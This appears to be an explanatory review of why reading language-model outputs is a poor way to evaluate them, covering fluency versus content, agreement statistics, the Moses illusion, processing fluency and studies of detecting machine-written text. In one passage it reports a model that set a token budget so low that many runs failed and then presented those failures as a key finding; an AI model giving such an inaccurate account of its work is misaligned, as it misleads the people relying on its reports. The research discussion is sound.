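# Why it is hard to evaluate language models by reading their outputs

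## What does it mean to evaluate a language model by reading its outputs?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer to a question or a summary. The most direct way to evaluate one is to read what it writes. A researcher gives the model a set of requests and asks people, called evaluators, to judge the outputs. Some evaluators have professional knowledge of the subject, but many are crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for short paid tasks and who usually have no training in the subject. Researchers use these judgments to compare models. Developers also train models to produce outputs that people approve of, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

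A text can be smooth, grammatical and confident and still be wrong or empty, and a reader who judges it by how it reads will approve it. How often readers make this mistake depends on who they are, what question they have to answer, and whether anyone checks their answers afterwards.

### Text without an answer key

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, from which it learns which strings of words are likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats the resulting model as a probability distribution over plausible strings, some of them valid and the rest errors. Likelihood is a better guide to some kinds of correctness than to others. Spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, so models rarely misspell, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, then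 on this analysis a model that has had only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, and each mistake will be a well-formed sentence containing a date. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a wrong title that sounded like computer science.

Some of a language model's answers are easy to check. Anyone can look up a dissertation title, and a program can mark sums and multiple-choice questions against an answer key. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*. But people also ask models for summaries, advice and essays, and a request to summarise a long article has many acceptable answers.

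Researchers long dealt with this by having a person write one good answer, the reference, and counting how many word sequences the model's text shared with it. The widely used measures BLEU and ROUGE work this way. But "the bridge opened in May" shares almost every word with "the bridge closed in May", while a good summary in different words may share few with any reference. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023) survey some twenty years of criticism of evaluation methods in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* and conclude that comparison with a reference becomes less reliable the more open-ended the task is. People also disagree about what a reference should contain. When Kryscinski and colleagues asked annotators in 2019 to pick out the most important sentences of a document, a majority agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per document. Reiter (2024) adds in *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs*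 that similarity to a reference makes no sense as a measure of quality once the model writes better than the person who wrote the reference.

Researchers ask people to read and evaluate outputs, though somewhat less than they used to. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four large conferences and found that the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Over the same years, the share using an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, rose from almost nothing to 46%. The obvious way to show that an LLM judge works is to compare its grades with those of human readers, but only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly reported such a comparison.

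### Fluency and content

Fluency is how natural, grammatical and easy to read a text is, whatever its content. Content is everything else a reader might care about: whether the claims are true, fit together and answer the request, and whether there are enough of them. The following invented passage is fluent.

> The town library extended its opening hours in January, and the number of visits rose every single month until December. After the sharp drop in March, staff were delighted to see the reading room fill up again. The longer hours also raised exam results at the local school. A library is, after all, more than a building, and its future will depend on the choices we make today.

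The passage has no language errors, but visits cannot have risen every month until December and also dropped in March. The claim that the library improved exam results may be true, but the passage includes no figures, no comparison with another town, and no explanation of how a reading room affects a school's marks. The closing sentence would fit any library, and with one word changed it would fit any hospital. Text like this is shallow, meaning that it reads well but its content is wrong, inconsistent, irrelevant or thin.

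A reader has to find each of these faults in a different way. The reader can catch the contradiction by comparing one sentence with another, but has to look for outside evidence to check the exam claim. The empty sentence contains nothing false, so someone looking for errors may miss it. The reader notices it only after trying to delete it and finding that nothing is missing.

The same kind of fault occurs in professional work. Hong and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that their own staff do. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the token budget, the limit on how much text those models could produce, so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Such a finding can be well written, and a reader cannot see the mistake without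 knowing the experiment's settings. The two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two in the title, still fell short of the employee standard.

Evaluating an output's content also involves more than checking whether it is true. Reiter showed a doctor a health-related output from a published paper, where it was presumably meant as a good example. The doctor was horrified and said she would never say such a thing to a patient. Reiter's research group often sees texts that are readable and accurate but still the wrong thing to say.

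Fluency and content are separate but related. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a 2015 reanalysis by Graham of summaries that people had rated for language quality and for how much of the source's meaning they covered. The two ratings had almost no correlation, yet a summary needed good language to score high on coverage. A garbled summary cannot convey much, while a polished one may convey a lot or very little. Good prose is therefore only weak evidence of good content, though bad prose is some evidence of bad content.

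The word "fluency" needs a fixed meaning because researchers have used it loosely. In a 2020 review of 165 papers, Howcroft and colleagues found that it stood for 15 different criteria. More than half of the 478 evaluation questions they examined did not define the quality being judged, which left many evaluators to decide for themselves what it meant.

### How evaluators give a verdict

In an overall rating, the evaluator gives the whole output a single score, often from 1 to 5, and largely decides alone what matters. This is quick and cheap, but the score doesn't record the evaluator's reasons. A 4 for the library passage might come from someone who noticed the contradiction and forgave it, or from someone who didn't notice it. The scores also aren't very stable. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in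 which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same items again after a short interval. Scores in the middle of the scale tend to change more than extreme ones.

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two outputs for the same request and chooses the better one. Evaluators don't have to define what each score on a rating scale means, and a statistical method such as the Bradley-Terry model can turn many such choices into a ranking of models. Experimenters have to shuffle the order of the two outputs because the first can influence how the evaluator judges the second. Since the evaluator judges the outputs only relative to each other, one can win even if both contain the same false claim.

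In error annotation, the evaluator marks each faulty passage and gives it a type and a severity. The drop in March, for example, might be marked "contradiction, major". The best-known scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), comes from the evaluation of translations. Error annotation is slow. Gehrmann and colleagues describe Thomson and Reiter's protocol for checking the accuracy of texts. Thomson and Reiter reported that a single 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about 30 US dollars. Agreement between annotators was high, and they caught categories of error that automatic measures could not detect.

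Elangovan and colleagues class both ratings and preferences as measures of perception. Both record what a person thinks of a text, and a person can like a system that works badly. They don't show whether a drafted email saves its user time, so someone has to time the task to find out.

### Reliability and validity

An evaluation method is reliable if it gives the same result when other evaluators apply it, or when the same evaluators apply it again. It is valid if it correctly measures what it is supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much is reliable but not valid.

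*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows how validity can fail. In the experiment, 162 people each read a web page about one of six models and then worked with that model. The page described the model accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker than it was. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the work people produced with the model, which GPT-5 scored against a list of criteria, depended on the model's true capability and not on the description. People's impressions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and these changes had no significant relation to the quality of the work. The impressions were of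 a whole session, so the result does not carry over directly to verdicts on single texts. But it does show how ratings could agree without being valid, because if everyone had read the same flattering page, the ratings might have agreed well and all been too high.

Researchers mostly report reliability, because it is much easier to measure. They usually measure it by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often evaluators give the same verdict. The raw percentage can be very misleading. For example, if two evaluators each approve 90 out of 100 texts and give the same verdict on 82, they agree no more often than we would expect if each had picked 90 texts at random.

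| | B approves | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A approves** | 81 | 9 |
| **A rejects** | 9 | 1 |

Agreement of 82% looks respectable. Now suppose that neither evaluator read anything, and each simply approved nine texts in ten at random. They would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the texts and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which again makes 82%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. With *a* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement that chance predicts,

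kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*) = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Some statisticians think kappa too harsh when one verdict dominates. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. Nearly all the trials assigned individuals, and the evaluators' agreement was 84%. Kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues prefer a statistic called AC1, which Kilem Gwet proposed in the early 2000s. It has the same form as kappa but a different deduction for chance, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average approval rate. In the example that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so

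AC1 = (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78.

The same verdicts thus give 0 on kappa and 0.78 on Gwet's measure, because the two estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses the agreement expected from two evaluators who each approve 90% of texts but decide every text independently. Gwet supposed instead that evaluators are certain about some texts and guess on the others, with equal odds of approving or rejecting. Such guesses would push the approval rate towards one half, so a rate of 90% suggests few of them, and the deduction for chance agreement is small.

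Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 can be high when there is no association between the two sets of verdicts, as in this example. It can even be high when agreement is as low as the approval rates allow. If two evaluators each approve 90% of texts, they can disagree on at most 20%, and at that level of disagreement AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also warn against applying kappa's customary labels, such as "almost perfect" for values above 0.8, to AC1.

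The objection is strong for anyone who suspects that evaluators approve fluent text by habit. Kappa understates the reliability of two careful readers if 90% of the texts really are good, but AC1 overstates the evaluators' reliability if they approve nearly everything they see. The statistics can't settle which is the case, which is a good reason to report both. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that some recent language research does this. A wide gap between the two values is a sign that one verdict dominates.

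Real data can look much like the invented example. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual points in peer reviews were correct. On 568 points by human reviewers, pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81, as one would expect if each scientist accepted about nine points in ten. On 340 points written by AI, agreement and AC1 were nearly the same, at 87.6% and 0.84, but kappa was 0.47. The percentages alone don't show that the scientists' agreement on the human points was barely better than chance.

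None of these numbers measures whether a verdict is correct, because the formulas use only the evaluators' own answers. Two people who approve every fluent falsehood and reject every clumsy truth will have a kappa of 1 and an AC1 of 1, and they will be wrong every time. Shared ignorance also produces agreement. In a milder case reported by Zec and colleagues, evaluators also had to name the design of each trial, and they tended to choose the most common one because they lacked the expertise to recognise the rarer ones.

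To find out whether evaluators are right, a researcher needs the ground truth, which is the correct verdict as established by a more reliable method than the one being tested. That method might be running a computer program or tracing a factual claim to a source. Researchers also use the term more loosely, which causes confusion. Gehrmann and colleagues observe that researchers who test automatic measures commonly treat human verdicts as the ground truth, although those verdicts have serious problems of their own.

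When the ground truth is known, one can calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. This rate can be alarmingly high even when other figures look good. Suppose that 20 of the 100 texts in the example are wrong and an evaluator approves 90. Even if all ten rejected texts are wrong, the evaluator has approved the other ten wrong texts, so the false positive rate is 50%, although 90% of the verdicts are correct. If the evaluator rejected ten texts at random, they would approve about 18 of the 20 wrong texts.

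Calculating the rate requires outputs whose faults are already known. Researchers therefore use questions with established answers, or add errors to sound texts. There may be no ground truth for a story or a strategy paper as a whole, only for particular claims in it.

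## How can a reader approve a text without understanding it?

An evaluator can look at every line of an output, give it a 4 out of 5, and be unable to say a minute later what it claimed. Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) argued that people read this way much of the time, and that language models had become good enough to write text that people accept when they do. She wrote the essay just after OpenAI published samples of text from GPT-2, an early language model far weaker than current ones.

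### Constantin's argument

The samples imitated familiar kinds of writing, such as a science press release, a news story about stolen nuclear material, a celebrity gossip post and a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*. OpenAI disclosed that it had chosen good ones. When Constantin skimmed them, they all looked normal to her, and she would not have guessed that a machine had written them.

When she read them carefully, they made little sense. The press release says the unicorns were named after their distinctive horn, then calls them four-horned in the next sentence. It later suggests that unicorns came into being when a human met a unicorn. In the Tolkien scene, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy, scientists rebuild his brain using a sample from his chest, and a human brain measures one and a half cubic centimetres, roughly a thousandth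 of its real size. A reader can find most of these faults without special knowledge, just by remembering one phrase while reading the next.

Constantin noticed that she paid more attention when the subject interested her. A sample about Spanish history seemed obviously absurd to her, while one about video games, which she doesn't care about, seemed fine. A few of her acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws.

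People often fail to take in a paragraph but trust that its author knew what it meant. Constantin reports that this feels exactly like failing to take in a paragraph that has no meaning, so readers can't tell from the feeling which has happened. They usually blame themselves, a habit she calls "default to humility". She recommends "default to null" instead, which means treating a passage they don't understand as if they had never read it. An evaluator who did this would give no credit for a passage they could not restate. That is difficult with an overall rating, which has no place to record which passages the evaluator didn't understand.

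Constantin draws on *Better Babblers*, a blog post by Robin Hanson, an economist who had graded student essays for eighteen years. Hanson describes writing as knowledge of how words correlate, such as which word best follows the last one or the last two, with similar patterns for sentences and chapters. A machine or a student can learn the simpler correlations from examples. Others come from what Hanson calls deep structure, a grasp of how the concepts fit together, and are much harder to learn that way. Hanson's median student knows which words go together and which combinations sound good, but when the correct answer to an exam question differs from the one these associations suggest, most students get it wrong. Hanson calls talk that relies on simple correlations "babbling", and finds it in polite conversation, inspirational talks and what public intellectuals say about subjects they don't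 understand.

Constantin concludes that a text can make a good impression without any reasoning behind it. She had seen something similar in job interviews, where all the applicants seemed bright but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem. Those who could had not seemed any brighter than the rest.

Constantin's argument about readers doesn't depend on her view that explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning, which was fair in 2019 but is no longer true. Someone who approves a text for its style will do so whether a person or a model wrote it, and most of Hanson's babblers were people.

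Several readers objected in the comments. Some said they could judge a person's intelligence quite well from conversation, and Constantin conceded that her own experience was probably less universal than she had assumed. When she compared GPT-2's writing to the average post on the blogging site Medium, one commenter replied that GPT-2 was obviously incoherent in a way that online writing rarely is, and asked for examples, ideally chosen at random. Another asked how many people the samples had fooled. Readers can't tell from the essay, because its evidence is one person's introspection, a few acquaintances and a set of texts that OpenAI had selected.

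One commenter objected instead that readers may correct a text's meaning without noticing, as they do with a repeated "the". They work out what the author must have meant and take away that more sensible version. Another commenter had read some of the absurd passages as the work of a sloppy writer. On this view, readers' effort goes into supplying sense that the text lacks, so asking them to try harder might achieve less than Constantin hoped.

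### The Moses illusion

Psychologists have studied this kind of oversight for decades. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although they knew that the man in the story was Noah. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), people gave the expected wrong answer to four questions of this kind 52.3% of the time, even though Erickson and Mattson had told them that some questions might be faulty. When the experimenters rewrote the questions as statements and asked whether they were true, the rate fell to 26.5%. The error disappeared when they replaced Moses with Nixon.

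A common explanation is partial matching, in which the reader compares the sentence with what they remember and stops once enough of it fits. Moses is a biblical patriarch like Noah, so he fits well enough, but Nixon does not. This is a problem for anyone checking a language model's work, because a model that has learned which strings are likely will write "Moses" for "Noah" far more often than "Nixon".

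People overlook contradictions within a text too. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis, tabulates twenty years of these experiments. In one from 1993, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury "the surviving dead", and only 23% noticed the contradiction. In another, they asked where to bury the survivors of an accident. Between 73% and 93% of people objected when the accident was a bicycle crash, depending on the wording, but only 26% to 46% did when it was a plane crash. People expect burials after a plane crash, so the question seemed to make sense.

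Looking for errors helps readers find them, but they still miss some. In 1987, Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs. Participants found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses, where writers tend to put what they take for granted. In a 1997 Dutch experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, people missed 32.9% of the substitutions when the instructions balanced speed and accuracy, and 18.3% when the instructions stressed accuracy.

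Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people make the mistake because they are being polite or because they don't care. Someone might notice that the question wrongly names Moses but answer "two" anyway, since the experimenter evidently wanted a number. So each question came with four possible answers, including that it could not be answered. The 98 German students still answered an average of 9.7 of the 20 faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. A second experiment, with 200 online workers, also tested whether they knew the relevant facts. The illusion rate was 52% for the questions on which they did, against 54% for all questions.

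In two further experiments with 613 students in total, the researchers offered some students up to €12, adding 30 cents for each correct answer and deducting 30 for each wrong one. Students without this incentive fell for an average of 8.9 of the 20 faulty questions, and those with the highest incentive for 7.8. The students who could lose money answered "don't know" more often, but their total number of correct answers did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that effort plays only a minor part. This supports the commenter who thought that readers repair what they read, and it suggests that paying evaluators more would not be enough to get better evaluations.

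Constantin's claim that the two kinds of failure feel identical may be too strong. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that people who fail to notice the wrong name still tend to be less confident in their answers, even with little chance to deliberate. Asking evaluators how sure they are might capture some of this lower confidence, which a score of 4 alone does not record.

### Ease, depth and delivery

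The Moses experiments used facts that people knew. When readers don't know the facts, they may judge a statement by how easy it is to take in. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency. Fluent writing is one cause of it, and others are clear print and having come across the statement before.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in colours that stood out against a white background, and others were in paler colours. The students judged the paler statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the clearer ones significantly more often. The difference was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

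Showing a statement in high-contrast colours may not make readers more likely to believe it. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a related 2008 experiment. Participants read high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to believe those statements. A meta-analysis of these and earlier studies also cast doubt on the effect of contrast. There is much stronger evidence that repetition makes statements more believable. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered 182 studies of repetition with 31,184 participants. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, which is more recent than Aktepe and Heck's paper, describes the effect of repetition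 as very robust and the results for contrast as mixed.

Contrast is a crude stand-in for good prose. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a closer test, an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh. People were more inclined to believe that birds of a feather flock together than that they "flock conjointly". The wording made the difference, but we can't infer from a rhyming proverb how readers will treat a page of argument.

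Making a text harder to read does not reliably solve this problem. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question in a hard-to-read font, and more people noticed the error. But fewer people correctly answered a question with no error, so the font seems to have made them distrust their first response whether it was right or wrong. Another experiment suggested that a hard-to-read font helps people solve maths puzzles, but when Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled it with 16 replication attempts, they found that the font had no effect on how many people solved them.

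Readers can find a sentence profound even when it has no clear meaning. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, collected sentences that computer programs had assembled from buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In their first study, 280 students rated the profundity of ten such sentences from 1, "not at all profound", to 5, "very profound". The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about 27% of the students gave an average of 3 or more. People who relied more on intuition tended to give higher ratings. The question itself may have encouraged high ratings, because someone asked how profound a sentence is will naturally look for something profound in it. Evaluators asked to rate an output's insight are in much the same position.

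In the best-known demonstration that empty content can win approval, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) introduced an actor as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He gave a lecture on game theory in the education of physicians, full of jokes, invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers heard it in person. Another 11 mental health professionals and 33 educators and administrators watched a recording. All three groups gave mostly favourable answers to a questionnaire about the lecture. The experimenters did not include a meaningful lecture for comparison, so we can't tell how much the lack of content lowered his ratings.

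Naftulin and colleagues thought the audience had been seduced into believing that they had learned something. In 2014 Peer and Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students and also asked them whether they had learned anything. The students again rated the lecture highly and enjoyed it, but they did not think they had learned anything, which did not support the usual explanation. A favourable overall rating may therefore come from a reader who knows that a text is empty but was never asked about that.

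### Three causes of wrongful approval

These experiments differ in what the reader lacked. Consider three invented sentences from a model's summary of a clinic's records.

> The patient took 20 mg twice a day, a daily total of 60 mg. Ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, is safe throughout pregnancy. Of the 212 patients in the records, 31 reported a cough.

Anyone who does the sum can see that the first sentence is wrong. An evaluator who approves it has been inattentive, meaning that they had what they needed to catch the error but didn't use it. They may have been bored, or the sentence may have looked enough like a correct one. The examples of GPT-2's unicorns and the surviving dead are also cases of inattention, as is the Moses example for readers who know the story.

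The second sentence is false, because ramipril can seriously harm a fetus. A pharmacist would know this, but a crowd worker without medical training could approve the sentence because they lack the knowledge to see the error. Reber and Schwarz's students were in the same position with the obscure cities, and so were the members of Dr Fox's audience who had never studied game theory.

The pharmacist can't tell whether the third sentence is true either. Checking it requires counting the patients in the records, and an evaluator who sees only the summary doesn't have them. Anyone who reads only GPT-6 Astra's account of its pilot experiment at Epoch AI also lacks access to the evidence behind it.

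Close reading helps only with errors missed through inattention, and the Moses experiments suggest that it doesn't catch all of those. Inattention and lack of knowledge can also combine. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions with false assumptions, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students noticed more errors in their own subject than in the other one, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined. An expert evaluator may therefore miss errors that they know enough to catch.

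Constantin's rule, "default to null", has a similar limit. It applies when a reader notices that they have not understood something. Every reader of the summary understands the sentence about the cough, but understanding it doesn't tell them whether to believe it.

This matters more now than it did in 2019, when an attentive reader could find GPT-2's faults without help. Current models rarely make mistakes like giving a unicorn the wrong number of horns. As early as 2021, Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's text from human writing. As obvious contradictions disappear, a larger share of the remaining errors will take knowledge or evidence to find. Style may make these errors even harder to notice. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, making the wording more assertive was enough to make evaluators notice fewer factual errors. Readers who learned to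 spot machine text by its absurdities may even take their absence as a sign that the content is sound.

### When most outputs are right

A good counterargument is that if strong models are usually right, a reader who trusts their fluent answers will usually be right too.

Reber and Unkelbach make the general case with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a statement is true once we know that it is fluent:

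P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider statements that a person has met before, and assume that meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The two fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has met. If most of those statements are true, so are most of the fluent ones. They think this share is high, because people generally say what they believe and because a false claim has many variants while the true one gets repeated. They also cite a comparison of Wikipedia with a professional cancer database, which found error rates under 2% in both.

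In one worked example, 90 of 100 fluent statements are true, and people judge 60% of the statements to be true. The 60% comes from an experiment in which 71 students judged statements they had seen half an hour before. People therefore judge 54 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones correctly, or 58% in all, which is better than tossing a coin. But calling every statement true would have been right 90% of the time. If true and false statements are equally fluent, fluency can't help anyone tell them apart, and relying on it beats a coin toss only because most of the statements are true.

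People can learn to distrust text that is easy to read. In a 2007 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, Unkelbach showed participants easy-to-read statements that were false and hard-to-read statements that were true. Afterwards, participants tended to disbelieve new statements that were easy to read. Readers may therefore trust good prose because, in their experience, it has mostly come from people who knew their subject. That experience is a poor guide to judging a model that writes equally well about every subject.

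The reply is still correct, though incomplete, and a calculation shows how much it can explain. Suppose an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and readers approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A newer model answers 90 correctly, and all its answers are more polished, so readers approve 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

| Per 100 answers | Older model | Newer model |
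|---|---|---|
| Right answers that readers approve | 45 | 85.5 |
| Wrong answers that readers approve | 20 | 8 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 69% | 91% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 80% |

The readers have become much worse at catching errors, but the answers they approve are correct more often, and they accept 8 wrong answers instead of 20. For someone who only wants a correct answer, the newer model is better, and the readers' poor error-catching does little harm.

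But reading the newer model's answers does little good either. With the older model, 50% of all answers were right, compared with 69% of the answers readers approved. With the newer one, the figures are 90% and 91%. Readers judge 87.5 of every 100 answers from the newer model correctly, approving 85.5 right ones and rejecting 2 wrong ones, whereas approving all 100 without reading them would give 90 correct verdicts.

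The benefit also depends on the questions. If the same readers give the newer model harder tasks, on which it is right only 40% of the time, and keep approving at the same rates, they will accept 38 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so most of what they approve will be wrong. Careful evaluation is most useful on hard tasks, where people can least rely on the model usually being right.

A person who wants to compare models has a further problem. If *c* is the share of a model's answers that are correct, *h* the share of correct answers that readers approve, and *f* their false positive rate, then

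approval rate = *f* + *c*(*h* − *f*).

The difference between two models' approval rates is therefore their difference in correctness multiplied by *h* − *f*. For readers of the newer model, this factor is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. They would approve 93.5% of answers from a model that is right 90% of the time and 90.5% from an equally polished model that is right 70% of the time, so a difference of 20 percentage points in correctness becomes a difference of 3 in approval. To detect that difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a researcher would need about 1,300 answers from each model, compared with about 60 if an answer key were available.

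Reading more answers won't show which model is more accurate if one writes better than the other. Suppose the weaker model is right 70% of the time, but writes so well that readers approve 97% of its right answers and 92% of its wrong ones. Readers then approve 95.5% of its answers overall, which is a higher rate than for the stronger model, even though the stronger model is right far more often.

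## What do readers respond to when they judge machine-written text?

If readers prefer a less accurate model to a more accurate one, they must be responding to something besides correctness. Researchers have tried to identify these other influences by asking readers for their reasons, and by changing a text's tone, length or references to see whether readers' judgments change. Many early experiments instead asked readers whether a person or a machine had written the text.

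### Guessing who wrote a text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) studied how 780 crowd workers judged whether text was written by a person or a machine. Each worker read five stories, five local news articles or five recipes. People had written some of the passages, and a single model, either GPT-2 or its larger successor GPT-3, had written the others. The workers rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and commented on it.

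Workers who saw GPT-2's passages guessed right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They guessed "human" about two-thirds of the time, although people had written only half of the texts. They were also as confident as the workers who saw GPT-2's text, choosing one of the two "definitely" options about as often. They hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.05 or less for all three kinds of text.

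The workers' comments help explain this. Clark and colleagues labelled 150 comments from the GPT-3 groups by topic. Form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, accounted for 47% of the labels, and content for 25%. The rest concerned what machines can and can't do, and many workers' beliefs about this were out of date. One thought that AI usually had terrible grammar, which was not true of GPT-3. Workers also disagreed about whether language errors were a sign of a human or a machine author.

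The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers a short training before the same task. Some read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Others practised on three texts and learned the answers, and a third group practised on three pairs, each with one text by a person and one by GPT-3. Accuracy was 52% with the advice, 55% with single texts and 53% with pairs. Only practice on single texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and the difference was not significant within any one kind of text. This practice also drew workers' attention to content, and the share of labels about content doubled to 50%.

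Some readers are much better than others at telling machine-written text from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected 150 non-fiction articles from American publications such as *National Geographic* and had models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles and similar lengths. GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first batch of 60. Four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the machine articles in that batch as AI, and about 52% of the human ones. They were close to guessing, but their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. Five people who often used language models to write or edit flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and no more than 4% of the human ones.

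These five frequent users then read the other four batches. Some of the articles came from models that most of them had not used, and in one batch GPT-4o's text was rewritten a second time to disguise it. For the last batch, the researchers asked the readers how they recognized AI writing, compiled the answers into a guide, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid everything in it. The five readers' majority vote was still wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles. They had received no training and never learned which answers were right.

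Five people are a small sample, and the researchers chose them with some idea of how they would do. One of the first five annotators they hired was almost perfect, so they looked for four more with a similar background. All four also did well, which supports the link with experience but doesn't show how well an average ChatGPT user would do. The five also weren't all reliable individually. One flagged 93% of the rewritten GPT-4o articles but only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the o1-pro articles written to the guide, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

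The frequent users relied on form too. They mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, often naming words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 35.9%, including the habit of listing exactly three things, originality in 23.7%, and quotations in 22.3%, for example when every expert in an article spoke the same way. One of them paid attention to names, and an Emily or a Sarah appears in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The people who did not write with models looked at many of the same features but had the wrong beliefs about them, treating any unusual word as a sign of AI and expecting people to write more grammatically than machines.

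The five readers knew well how models write. Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to help in the same way. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German theses and recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In another, eight spine surgeons could not tell whether a person or a model had written applicants' personal statements.

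Readers may also respond to things that researchers have not managed to measure. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write an opinion piece with a chatbot and warned half of them that a detector would scan it. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges chose which of two pieces a human had written, and they picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. The two sets of texts did not differ in vocabulary, sentence structure or any other feature that Tabach measured. But the significance test treated the comparisons as independent. With so few writers, two or three who wrote unusually well could have produced the difference.

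People no longer have to identify AI writing themselves. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that models such as Claude Fable 5.2 recognise it about as well as specialised detectors do, and can often name the company whose model wrote it.

### Why recognising a text is different from judging it

Researchers asked readers whether a person or a machine wrote a passage because the guess could stand in for a judgement of quality. When machine text was clumsy, a passage that readers took for human writing was probably a better one. With good models, the guess is no longer a reliable sign of quality.

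> The Peace of Westphalia, signed in 1648, stands as a testament to the crucial role of diplomacy. btw westphalia was 1684 i think, it ended the thirty years war

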